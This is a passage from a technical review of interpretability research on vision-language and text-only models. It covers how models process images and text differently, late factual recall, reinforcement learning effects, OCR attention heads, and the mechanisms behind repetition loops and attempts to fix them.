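Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The same news summary reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University regards it as little more than a hunch. The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and how strong an activation must be to count. In a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single dominant role, but some are polysemantic.

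*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John". In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

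Even if most neurons have clear roles, a circuit may contain too many of them to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This measurement doesn't show whether each neuron has a single role.

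The late-2026 findings weaken the general case for learned features, but they come mainly from language models working on text. They do not establish that neurons in a vision-language model, or hidden units in CLIP, respond as cleanly to visual tokens. Researchers could test this by tracing circuits through neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) did so for language models in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that neurons gave as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders. A neuron graph of the six-fingered hand still would not explain the attention patterns, but it would need no error nodes, so gaps in the transcoders could no longer explain the missing "six".

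## Comparing images with text, and models before and after training

If a model can count the bananas in a written list but not in a photograph, it can probably count, and its errors more likely come from how it processes the image. Some researchers therefore give a model the same task as text and as an image, and compare its internal computations. Others use the same form of input and compare a model before and after training, to see which internal changes accompany fewer errors. Both designs assume that nothing else differs between the two cases, which is hard to ensure.

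### The same task in pictures and words

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) built five such tasks in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. For counting, the model received either a list such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree" or a generated picture of objects, followed by a question about one type of object. The table gives the models' accuracy on text first, then on images.

| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B | Pixtral-12B | Gemma 3 12B |
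|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 79% / 71% | 49% / 66% | 89% / 73% |
| Arithmetic | 99% / 68% | 26% / 23% | 99% / 88% |
| Colour of the nth object | 87% / 74% | 77% / 81% | 76% / 46% |
| Facts about a person or landmark | 74% / 68% | 83% / 45% | 81% / 67% |
| Mood of a scene | 97% / 93% | 98% / 70% | 99% / 93% |

To find the circuit for each task, the researchers paired prompts that have different answers and estimated what patching each component between them would do. Running every patch would take too long, so they used attribution patching, which multiplies the difference in a component's activation by the slope of the logit difference:

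$$\text{score}(u) \approx \left| (a'_u - a_u)\, \frac{\partial \Delta}{\partial a_u} \right|$$

Here $a_u$ and $a'_u$ are the activations of component $u$ on the two prompts, and the slope is an average over five points between them. A component is one attention head or one MLP neuron at one position. They then kept the smallest set of top-scoring components with a faithfulness above 80%, where

$$F = \frac{\Delta_{\text{circuit}} - \Delta_{\text{none}}}{\Delta_{\text{full}} - \Delta_{\text{none}}}$$

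The three values are logit differences measured with only the circuit, no components, or the full model running on the original prompt. Any remaining components take their activations from the other prompt. On average, the text circuits contained 7% of all components and the image circuits contained 15%.

The text and image circuits for a task shared only 18% of their components, measured as the number of shared components divided by the number of distinct components across both circuits, adjusted for chance. The overlap was close to zero for components that process the picture or list, 12% for those that process the question, and 38% at the last token, where the answer begins. The circuits' difference in size could explain part of the low overlap, since a circuit of 7 components that lay entirely inside one of 15 would score only 47% before the adjustment.

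Different components can do the same job, so Nikankin and colleagues also swapped parts of the circuits. Putting the text circuit's question or answer components into the image circuit, or the reverse, hardly affected faithfulness. Swapping the components that process the picture or list reduced faithfulness as much as using random components. The model therefore treats the two forms differently mainly when it processes the picture or list, before it deals with the question. This does not yet explain the errors, because a model that did equally well on both forms could show the same pattern.

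### Feeding late states back into earlier layers

To look for an explanation, the researchers compared the hidden state of each visual token with those of the matching text at the same layer. The similarity rose slowly with depth and was highest after the model had moved most of the image information to later positions. They suggest that visual tokens become text-like too late to be of much use.

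They tested this with back-patching. The researchers ran the model on an image and saved the visual tokens' hidden states from a late layer, then ran it on the same image again and inserted those states at an earlier layer. When Gemma counted objects, for example, they moved the states from around layer 36 to around layer 5. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap between images and text. On 3,000 ordinary questions from VQAv2, the gains were 3.2 to 4.6 points.

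These averages are probably too high, because the researchers report the best pair of layers for each model and task. Pixtral's gain of 17.8 points on the mood of a scene also accounts for about a quarter of the total across the 15 combinations.

Back-patching gives the visual tokens extra processing as well as making them more text-like. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues back-patched the text prompts, and the gains were smaller than for images in about 79% of cases. But the models already answered several text tasks almost perfectly, so they had little room to improve on those tasks. Extra processing could therefore explain more of the improvement than the control suggests.

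The resemblance may also appear late partly because states are compared at the same layer. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared visual tokens with text states from any layer and found that visual tokens in early layers most resemble text in the middle layers. On average, this method found an interpretable match for 68% of visual tokens, compared with 24% for the logit lens. Visual tokens may therefore already carry much of their meaning when they enter the backbone, but in a form that its early layers do not normally receive.

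The gap between images and text can't be caused only by visual tokens coming to resemble text late in the network. Gemma's visual tokens resembled the matching text through most of the network, yet it was 30 points worse at naming an object's colour from a picture than from text.

### When the picture is the harder version

The picture may be harder to read than the text. A list names every tree, but with a picture the model has to find the trees and separate them. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) paired images that show something contrary to fact with sentences stating the same thing. Untrained models scored 33% with images and 49% with sentences for colour, and 3% and 60% for counts. The gap was largest where the property is hard to see, as we would expect if much of the gap comes from the difficulty of reading the image.

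Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, turned written questions into images and found that the choice of font changed accuracy by up to 38 points. Most of the seven models also wrote far less when the question was an image, often leaving out intermediate steps. Training a model to reason about the image as it had about the text closed the accuracy gap between the two formats. Shortened reasoning is unlikely to explain the results of Nikankin and colleagues, because their tasks required one-word answers, but it could easily distort comparisons that allow longer answers.

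### Recalling facts about a pictured object

A vision-language model can recognise an object correctly and still get a fact about it wrong, such as dating the Eiffel Tower to 1925. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, studied such errors in 14 models. They first asked each model to name the pictured person, place or thing, and kept only the questions where it did so correctly. They then compared its factual answers with those of its original language backbone, which was given the name in text. For models trained on images and text together from the start, they used the same model for both sets of answers.

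Eleven of the 14 models did worse with the picture. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 questions for six of the models. The last two columns come from a second run, in which the models were prompted to give some reasoning before answering.

| Model | Named | Pictured | Named, with reasoning | Pictured, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
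| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

Venhoff and colleagues explain the loss as a two-step problem. In a text-only model, early MLP layers respond to the words "Eiffel Tower" by adding related facts to the hidden state, and later layers pick out the date. A model given a photograph must first identify the Eiffel Tower in it. If this happens only in the middle layers, the early layers that recall facts have already run.

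Attribution patching with noise gave results that fit this account. In the language backbones, early layers mattered at the words of the name and later layers at the last token. With image input, the three LLaVA models tested showed only the later-layer effect, while Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed both.

Probes that had to identify the object gave similar results. They did poorly in LLaVA's early layers and improved sharply from the middle onwards, but did well throughout Gemma and Qwen. These probes took their input from the question's words rather than the visual tokens, so they show when the object's identity reaches the question. LLaVA's visual tokens may have encoded it earlier.

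For a more direct test, the researchers gave each LLaVA model 100 questions that its backbone had answered correctly and it had not. They copied the early MLP outputs for the object's name from the backbone into the vision-language model, which corrected 35% of the answers on average. Copying them to random positions corrected 16%, and back-patching corrected 13%.

The difference between 35% and 16% is somewhat inflated, because the method inserted the outputs at the position that most favoured the backbone's answer, which was always correct, while the random positions were not chosen this way. The result shows that LLaVA can use the output of the early recall layers when it receives it, but not that it lacks this output because of late recognition. LLaVA may also have forgotten some facts, since its training changed its backbone. Asking LLaVA itself about the object by name would distinguish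 forgetting from late recognition.

The reasoning prompt was the simplest remedy. It asks the model to describe the image and identify the object in words, so that the early layers can process the object's name. This closed the gap for Pixtral-12B and GPT-4o and more than half of it for LLaVA-1.5-13B. But the gains do not closely match how late each model recognises objects. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which recognises them early, gained 15 points, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, which recognises them late, lost one point. Venhoff and colleagues attribute the loss to badly structured answers.

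### How often recognition itself fails

Gemma 3 12B's results depend heavily on the choice of questions. Venhoff and colleagues found that it recalled facts equally well from names and pictures. Nikankin and colleagues, who did not exclude objects that the model failed to recognise, found that it did 14 points worse with pictures. Their study also used different sets of people and landmarks for its 453 text prompts and 1,265 pictures, so some of the gap may come from the choice of subjects.

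Misrecognition is the larger problem in recent models that reason at length before answering. *Find the Clue, Not the Scene* (Min, Kim et al., 2026) tested four such models, with 9 to 30 billion parameters, on 1,257 questions about pictured subjects. An AI judge traced 76% of the errors to the model mistaking the subject for something else. When the question named the subject, the models answered 85% of those cases correctly, so they usually had the right fact stored but had retrieved one about the wrong subject.

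Late recall may still cause some of the remaining errors, though it is hard to detect from a model's internals. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict why four open models would fail. The probes predicted recognition failures fairly well, but gave only a weak signal of whether a model that had recognised the subject would recall the fact once it received the name.

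### What reinforcement learning changes

In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to copy examples. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-VL-3B in four simulated environments. In FrozenLake, one of the four, the model has to cross a grid without falling into holes, and reinforcement learning raised its success rate from 16% to 78%.

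The researchers also asked simple questions about still images, such as how many holes a map contains. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by up to about 11 points, but supervised fine-tuning did not improve it. Probes on the vision encoder's output stayed about as accurate, while probes on the backbone improved. In FrozenLake, the accuracy of the probe on layer 17 of 36 rose from 81% to 92%. The average attention to a visual token, relative to the average for all tokens, rose slightly, from 0.340 to 0.358.

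Zhang and colleagues tested whether attention affects accuracy by adding a constant to the attention scores of visual tokens in the second half of the untrained backbone. This corrected a net 9 of 180 answers in FrozenLake, 2 of 180 in a card game and 4 of 140 in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Accuracy in the fourth environment, a simulated home, rose by 1.75 points. The same change applied to text tokens lowered accuracy or left it unchanged. More attention to the image can therefore raise accuracy slightly, but the test does not show that the small shift in attention during training caused the improvement seen after training.

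The evidence that the model did not learn "how to perceive" is weaker. Before training, the FrozenLake probe was already more accurate at layer 17 (81%) than at the encoder's output (about 67%). The backbone gets its information about the image from the encoder, so the encoder probe must have missed some of that information, and it could also have missed an improvement from training.

Most counting errors remained after training. Even with the largest reported gain, the trained model would miscount the holes in about 60% of FrozenLake maps and the boxes in about 64% of Sokoban pictures, although it completed around 80% of the Sokoban puzzles. The FrozenLake probe gave the right count far more often than the model did. This may be another case of a model not using information it contains, but the probe was a small neural network trained to count holes, so it may have done some of the counting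 itself.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of training methods also can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data. Supervised fine-tuning used 2,400 expert demonstrations with reasoning written from templates, and a learning rate ten times that of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts, including its failures. When Min and colleagues trained two models on the same recognition questions with both methods, each method helped, and reinforcement learning was ahead by only about half a point. Fine-tuning the Qwen model on its own successful attempts would show how much of the difference Zhang and colleagues found comes from the data.

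### Heads that read text in images

Training can also turn a general model into a specialist in optical character recognition (OCR), the transcription of text in images. Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, looked for the heads responsible. They scored each head by how often it attended most to the part of the image containing the characters the model was writing. In the specialist PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, removing the top 20 heads raised the error rate on plain text from 2% to 62%, while removing random heads from the same layers left it at 2%. The effect on plain text was much smaller in another specialist, MinerU2.5 (3% to 7%).

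Many of these heads also copy words in text-only tasks. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a general model with 336 heads, 13 to 17 of the top 20 heads for reading images were also among the top 20 for copying text, compared with about one expected by chance. Nikankin and colleagues found low overlap using a different measure, which counted neurons as well as heads and tied each one to a position. Huangfu and colleagues looked at heads while the model was writing, the stage where the earlier study had also found the most overlap.

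The heads pass on the identity of each character. When the researchers kept the attention fixed but replaced the values at a "3" with those from an "8" in a matching image, the logits shifted towards "8". For plain text, the average shift was 4.5 points, compared with 0.7 for random heads. The model still wrote the original character, so other components must carry the information too.

Huangfu and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-2B on OCR, and 17 to 20 of the top 20 reading heads for each type of content stayed the same, though their relative importance changed. The reading heads mostly seem to predate this specialist training, like the copying heads that models with the same backbone share. But the training was short, with 12,000 examples, and a longer run might change more.

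The benefits were uneven. Qwen2-VL's error rate on plain text fell from 8.0% to 1.3%, but its formulas did not improve. Qwen3-VL's text error rate stayed just under 2%, while its score for tables rose from 0.79 to 0.92 out of 1. Some of the gain on tables may reflect better formatting, since the prompts also changed. Before training, removing 20 random heads damaged Qwen3-VL's tables almost as much as removing the reading heads did, but after training it did little harm. The analysis left out transcripts that reached the length limit, so it does not cover those that end in a repetition loop.

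## Repetition loops in captions, video descriptions and transcripts

When a model lists "a glass jar" hundreds of times, the image could contribute to the loop, for example by showing many similar things. The language backbone could also loop regardless of the image. Tests on videos and scanned documents measure how often models repeat themselves and how the rate changes with the input, but much of the research on the components behind loops uses text-only language models.

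### Repeated phrases in video descriptions

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *VIDEOSTF*, asked ten open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters to describe 10,000 videos of up to three minutes. The models always chose the likeliest next token, so chance played no part in the results. The main metric is the repetition rate,

$$RR = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[R_k > 1]$$

where $K$ is the number of descriptions and $R_k$ is the largest number of times that any sequence of five tokens occurs in description $k$. The term in the sum is 1 if some sequence occurs more than once and 0 otherwise. A second metric, repetition intensity, is the share of tokens that already occurred earlier in the description. The third is an entropy score, which falls as a few tokens make up more of the text.

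If each word is one token, "a glass jar a glass jar" has an intensity of 0.5 but contains no repeated five-token sequence. A third copy raises the intensity to 0.67, and "a glass jar a glass" now occurs twice, so the description counts towards the repetition rate.

The repetition rate ranged from 3% for LLaVA-Video-7B to 91% for ShareGPT4Video, both with 8 frames per video. Using 16, 24 or 32 frames made little difference. Most of these repeats were mild, since a single recurring phrase counts. With 32 frames, 82% of ShareGPT4Video's descriptions contained a repeat, but only 17% reached the 1,024-token limit. For Molmo2-8B, the figures were 72% and 23%.

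A description of two puppies is an example of the intermediate form. The model wrote five times that the puppies were "in the corner, facing each other", alternating between two events it had already described. Every sentence was grammatical and relevant, but the text stopped adding information. Models that repeated themselves could still answer multiple-choice questions about the same clips. LLaVA-Video-7B answered 84% of questions correctly for videos it had described with repeats and 87% for the others, and a closely related model got 85% in both cases. This suggests the repeats do not come from a general failure to understand the video.

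### What the video contributes

To test whether the video affects repetition, Cao and colleagues changed only the visual input on a subset of 800 videos, keeping each model and its prompt the same. The table shows the repetition rates. "Static" means one frame shown 16 times, and LLaVA-Video-7B-VO is a version trained only on video data.

| Model | No video | Black frames | Static | 1 frame | 16 frames |
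|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 56% | 2% | 0% | 9% | 7% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B-VO | 85% | 11% | 30% | 4% | 68% |
| ShareGPT4Video | 0% | 0% | 12% | 26% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 0% | 11% | 14% | 12% |
| Molmo2-8B | 0% | 0% | 27% | 15% | 63% |

A model's tendency to repeat without a video does not predict its tendency to repeat with one. LLaVA-Video-7B often repeated itself without a video, because it invented a frame-by-frame narration, but rarely did so with one. ShareGPT4Video and Molmo2 showed the opposite pattern. The language backbone's own repetition rate is not predictive either. Qwen3-8B, the text-only backbone of both Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-8B, repeated itself on 46% of the same prompts, while the rates for those two models with 16 frames were 12% and 63% respectively.

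A model that answers a missing video with a short refusal has little text in which to repeat itself, so a 0% repetition rate doesn't necessarily mean that its backbone resists loops.

The static video of 16 identical frames produced fewer repeats than 16 real frames in every model, though the difference in Qwen3-VL was only one point. This is evidence against the idea that models repeat themselves because neighbouring frames look alike. In the three models with high rates, repetition rose with the number of different frames, and most of the rise came by the eighth. The repeated phrases usually identified someone or something again, such as "woman in the green shirt". Cao and colleagues therefore link repetition to having to re-identify the same people and objects across frames.

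Length could explain part of this pattern, because more frames give a model more to describe and a longer description has more chances to contain a repeat. But it does not explain everything. When Cao and colleagues cut descriptions to their first 150 words, 59% of those from LLaVA-Video-7B-VO still contained a repeat, compared with 30% of those from LLaVA-Video-7B. Comparing descriptions of real and static videos at equal length would show how much of the difference between the two kinds of video remains.

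### Disrupted frames and attention to the video

Changing the order or number of frames usually increased repetition. In LLaVA-Video-7B, replacing 2 of 32 frames with frames from another video raised the repetition rate from 8% to 17%, while blurring the same two frames raised it only to 10%. An abrupt change of content therefore seems to increase repetition more than poor image quality does, at least in this model.

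Cao and colleagues also looked for a matching signal in the vision encoder. Across eight ways of altering the frames, the change in repetition correlated at 0.81 with the change in similarity between neighbouring frames. They take this as evidence that disrupting the short-range order of a video increases repetition. But the correlation depends on one alteration, shuffling all the frames, which reduced similarity far more than the others and slightly lowered repetition. Without it, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.2. Even the original correlation has the wrong sign for this explanation, because a positive value means that repetition tended to increase less when similarity fell more.

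An attacker who can edit the frames can use the same alterations to cause repetition, trying up to 30 random changes per video and stopping when the model repeats itself. This succeeded on up to 98% of the videos that had originally produced no repeats. Allowing so many attempts makes a high success rate easier to reach. If each change had an independent 12% chance of causing a repeat, 30 attempts would succeed about 98% of the time.

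A general loss of attention to the video, which would leave the model continuing from its own text, can't explain the loops, because attention falls about as much in descriptions without repeats. Cao and colleagues measured the share of attention on visual tokens in LLaVA-Video-7B-VO. Between the first 50 and last 50 tokens of a description, it fell from 19.3% to 9.6% when the description contained repeats and from 19.0% to 9.5% when it did not. These figures are averages over all heads and layers, so a few heads could still behave differently during a loop.

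### Training captions and repetition penalties

The two LLaVA-Video models offer the clearest evidence that training affects repetition. They share a backbone and a set of training videos, but one was also trained on images and other data. On the full test set with 16 frames, that model's repetition rate was 5%, compared with 67% for the one trained only on video. The video captions average 1,055 words and use "continues to" about twice each, so they may teach a model to keep writing when there is nothing left to describe. Repetitive captions can't be the whole cause, because Molmo2 often repeats itself even though the captions Cao and colleagues examined from its training data are among the least repetitive.

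A common remedy is a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token the model has already used. In LLaVA-Video-7B-VO, a strong penalty of 1.3 reduced the repetition rate from 61% to 10%, but it also reduced CLIPScore, a measure of how well the text matches the video, by 5.5%. In one case, the model wrote "in the black shirt" 13 times without the penalty. With the penalty, it repeated nothing but described groceries and a phone that were not in the video. The penalty can therefore replace a loop with a hallucination, because it also discourages words that an accurate description has to repeat.

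### How often transcripts run to the limit

Transcribing a document requires long, exact output, and loops waste computation because the model keeps generating text until it reaches the token limit. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested models on 496 pages in Brazilian Portuguese, including handwriting and legal documents. They counted a transcript as degenerate only if it reached the limit of 8,192 tokens and contained repeated passages. This definition is much stricter than one that requires only a single repeated phrase, so the rates can't be compared with those for video.

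Among the untuned models, the degeneration rate ranged from 0.6% of pages for Qwen2.5-VL-3B to 34% for Gemma 3 4B. Qwen3-VL-8B degenerated more often than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B (5.7% of pages compared with 2.4%), and DeepSeek-OCR did so on 22% even though it was built for transcription. The paper gives no degeneration rates for the commercial models it tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

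Cardoso and colleagues then trained five models in two stages. Supervised fine-tuning taught them to copy correct transcripts. Direct preference optimisation then trained them on pairs of transcripts for the same page, with looping transcripts as the rejected example wherever possible. For each pair, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_\ell \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_\ell \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

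where $x$ is the page, $y_w$ the preferred transcript, $y_\ell$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_0$ a fixed reference copy. The function $\sigma$ turns its input into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the model makes the good transcript more likely, and the looping one less likely, than the reference copy does. Supervised fine-tuning contains only correct transcripts, so it gives the model no example of a loop to avoid.

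| Model | Untuned | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.96% | 16.13% | 4.03% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 2.62% | 1.61% | 0.20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.42% | 1.61% | 1.01% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 1.41% | 1.01% | 0.40% or 0.60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.60% | 3.23% | 1.41% |

The paper gives two different final figures for olmOCR-2-7B. Preference training reduced loops in all five models, but some of the reductions involve very few pages. For example, the drop from 1.61% to 0.20% is from eight pages to one. Qwen2.5-VL-3B ended with more loops than it started with, although its transcripts had become much more accurate.

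The preference pairs also rewarded completeness, accuracy and correct formatting, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the looping examples. Training the same models on the pairs without loops would isolate it. The results also do not show what changed inside the networks.

### When a cache causes repetition

Researchers studying LLaDA-V, an 8-billion-parameter model that captions images, came closer to finding a mechanism because they could turn the repetition on and off. LLaDA-V is a diffusion model. It starts with a row of blank positions, predicts a token for every blank at once, keeps the most confident predictions and repeats this until the row is full, so it does not write from left to right. Each token can attend to the tokens before and after it.

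This makes caching harder. A model that writes from left to right can store the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuse them without error, because later tokens never change them. In a diffusion model, each newly filled position can change the hidden states of all the others, so stored values go out of date. dLLM-Cache saves time by reusing some outdated values. At each step, it recomputes the quarter of the response tokens that have changed most and refreshes the rest only periodically.

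In *Context Tokens are Anchors*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared LLaDA-V with and without this cache on 500 MSCOCO photographs. For captions of up to 512 tokens, the adjacent repetition rate (the share of tokens identical to the one before) rose from 0.2% without the cache to 14.3% with it. The share of captions with at least one such repeat rose from 6.9% to 82.3%. The model and task stayed the same, so the cache caused the increase.

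It is less clear how the cache causes repetition. Without the cache, attention in the deeper layers concentrates on nearby tokens, which Zhao and colleagues call context tokens. With the cache, attention looks scattered. The researchers also measured the entropy of the predictions at each layer for a token and its two nearest neighbours. Entropy normally falls in the deeper layers as the model becomes more certain, but it stayed high where the model repeated itself. Both patterns accompany the repetition, but either could be a side effect of out-of-date values rather than the step that produces the repeats.

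The remedy acts on both patterns. One part multiplies the attention between positions $i$ and $j$ by

$$G_{ij} = \gamma + (1-\gamma)\, e^{-(|i-j|/5)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$, the best setting in the paper's tests, a token's attention to itself keeps its full weight, attention to a token five places away keeps 68%, and attention to distant tokens keeps about half. The other part uses the entropy in layers 26 to 30 to discourage the model from filling positions where it is uncertain. The printed formula adds this entropy to the confidence score with a positive weight, which would favour uncertain positions, so the sign is probably an error.

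| Set-up, up to 512 tokens | Adjacent repetition | Captions with a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| No cache | 0.2% | 6.9% |
| Cache | 14.3% | 82.3% |
| Cache and attention change | 2.9% | 8.0% |
| Cache and entropy change | 3.2% | 10.6% |
| Cache and both changes | 1.2% | 6.3% |

The combined remedy removed most of the repetition and kept most of the cache's speed gain. On one set of open-ended questions, the model wrote 7 tokens per second without the cache, 23 with it, and 20 with the cache and remedy. The attention change worked, which supports the idea that scattered attention contributes to repetition, but delaying uncertain tokens might prevent repeats whatever their cause. A stronger test would be to scatter the uncached model's attention and see whether it starts to repeat itself. The study used one model and one cache method, and its explanation may not apply to models that write from left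 to right, where reusing the cache introduces no such error.

### How copying sustains itself

For models that write from left to right, the leading explanation is that a useful skill, continuing a pattern, takes over the output. Suppose a model has written

$$\text{a b c d e c d e c d e}$$

and must choose the next token. An induction head at the last "e" attends to the tokens that followed earlier copies of "e". Both times that token was "c", so the head raises the score of "c". In the usual account, it can find these positions because an earlier head has already recorded at each position which token came before it. Once the model writes "c", the same process favours "d" and then "e", and the context now contains another copy of the pattern.

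A model needs this copying skill to repeat a person's name correctly or follow the format of examples in a prompt. Transcription seems to rely on a similar skill, since Huangfu and colleagues found that many of the heads that read text in images also copy words in text-only tasks.

Each copy also makes the next one more likely. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) confirmed this in Pythia, a family of text-only models. Suppose a phrase has ten tokens and the model continues the loop with a probability of 90% at each token. It then completes another copy about 35% of the time. If repetition raises the probability at each token to 99%, it does so about 90% of the time. A system that always picks the most probable token is even less likely to leave the loop, because it continues as long as the repeated token ranks first.

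### Repetition neurons

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, looked for MLP neurons that take part in this process. They collected 1,000 repetitive texts from each of four text-only models of about 2 to 3 billion parameters. For every neuron, they compared its average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition began with its average over the 30 tokens after:

$$\Delta_n = \bar{a}_n^{\text{after}} - \bar{a}_n^{\text{before}}$$

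The neurons with the largest differences are the repetition neurons. Their activation keeps rising as the repetition continues. The last layer contains the most of them, with a second, smaller peak in the middle of the network.

A high $\Delta_n$ could simply mean that a neuron responds to predictable text, so the researchers switched off the selected neurons at the point where new texts began to repeat. This reduced the number of repetitive texts by up to 25%, and by up to 35% with the best settings, which was more than switching off random neurons did. The remaining repetition, roughly two thirds, had other causes or survived because other components took over.

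Activating the neurons had the opposite effect. In one text about kitchen sinks, the model finished its sentence and then began copying sentences it had written before the intervention. Activating random neurons also caused many repeats, though fewer, so disturbing a model in almost any way can push it into a loop. Other researchers have traced repetition in text-only models to learned features rather than to single neurons, and sparse autoencoders can extract these features.

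### Do induction heads activate the neurons?

Hiraoka and Inui found only a partial match between the layers with induction heads and those with repetition neurons. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui tested the connection by switching off both in Llama-3.1-8B (*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, 2025). The model had to learn from ten examples that sequences such as "X H X H" belong to one class and sequences such as "Z E W F" to another. The researchers measured recall, the share of patterned items that the model recognised, across five such tasks.

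Switching off 250 repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers lowered recall by 38 to 68 percentage points. Switching off the 3% of attention heads that behaved most like induction heads lowered it by 53 to 77 points. Switching off both lowered it by more than 90 points in three of the five tasks. Doan and colleagues infer that the heads detect a pattern and then activate the neurons.

Two separate routes to the answer could produce the same result, since removing both would also do more damage than removing one. Recall on items without a pattern also often rose, so part of the drop may reflect a shift towards the other label rather than a lost ability to detect patterns. A more direct test would switch off the heads and check whether the neurons still become active during a loop.

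The practical result does not depend on this chain. Switching off repetition neurons in the middle layers reduced repetitive text and lowered recall by at most 7 points with ten examples. It also changed translation scores by less than one point, whereas switching off the late neurons lowered them by 4 to 12 points.

### Different routes into a loop

Loops that look the same can involve different components. Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of 16,000 ordinary sentences, and 82% of the continuations fell into repetition. For comparison, they prompted the model with each repeated sequence written twice, which made it continue the same text by following an obvious pattern.

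The 1.4-billion-parameter version's predictions were confident from the first cycle of a natural loop. With the doubled prompt, they started out uncertain and became confident over the next few cycles. Two attention heads supported the repeated token in both cases, but in natural loops they peaked only after the text had repeated. A third head supported the loop only in the natural case, and a fourth only with the doubled prompt. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that a natural loop begins some other way and activates the copying skill once there is something to copy.

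The evidence about the heads comes from a trained version of the logit lens, which converts each head's output into token scores. These scores show which tokens a head promotes, but not whether the loop would stop without that head. If the suggestion is right, switching off induction heads might shorten loops without preventing the first repeat.

### Removing the repeated text from the cache

If earlier copies of the repeated text sustain a loop, hiding those copies from the model should end it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LoopGuard* on text-only models, using prompts designed to cause loops. Some prompts ask for strictly formatted data from long news articles, and others ask the model to correct and expand its own draft repeatedly. During a loop, some attention heads focus on the last stretch of text and keep attending to it.

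LoopGuard monitors the output for a falling variety of words, highly compressible text and unusually confident predictions. If these signs persist, it deletes the repeated passage from the key-value cache. It keeps the beginning of the prompt, a sparse sample of the distant context and some recent text from outside the loop. Xu and colleagues report that this reduced the share of looping outputs by more than 90 percentage points.

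They describe reuse of the cache as part of what sustains a loop, but the repeated text in the context sustains it, and the cache only stores values computed from that text. A model that writes from left to right would compute essentially the same values with no cache as with a complete one. The cache can make a loop worse when a system discards part of it to save memory, because many such systems keep the tokens that have received the most attention, which during a loop are the repeated ones.

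The intervention supports the view that loops depend on earlier copies of the repeated text. It doesn't identify which components use those copies, because deleting the text removes it for every head and neuron at once.

### Editing a few neurons in Gemma 4

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) changed the weights of four Gemma 4 models from Google to make them loop less. Their text-only prompts asked for long factual lists, such as the 88 constellations or every episode of *The Wire*. On the worst combination of model and prompt, seven of eight attempts looped. Some outputs repeated one phrase exactly, while others continued the list but repeated the same entry. The smallest model named 47 constellations, mostly correctly, and then wrote "Volans" for the remaining 41.

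To choose neurons, the researchers recorded a looping output and estimated how removing each neuron would change the probability of the repeated token $t$:

$$\Delta_n = -\sum_p a_n(p)\, \frac{\partial \log p(t \mid x_{\le p})}{\partial a_n(p)}$$

Here $a_n(p)$ is the neuron's activation at position $p$. A negative score means that removing the neuron should make the repeated token less likely, so the neuron promotes the loop. The researchers then edited the leading candidates and generated complete answers to see which edits worked. In the smallest model, the best edits were outside the layers where ablation had affected the repeated token most.

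In that model, called E2B, removing the three neurons that most favoured the loop reduced the number of loops in 128 outputs from 13 to 4. Inverting a single neuron, so that it subtracts from the residual stream what it used to add, eliminated all the loops. But the researchers had chosen this edit using the same prompts and random seeds. On 96 new outputs, the edit prevented 5 loops and caused 3, so the total fell only from 6 to 4.

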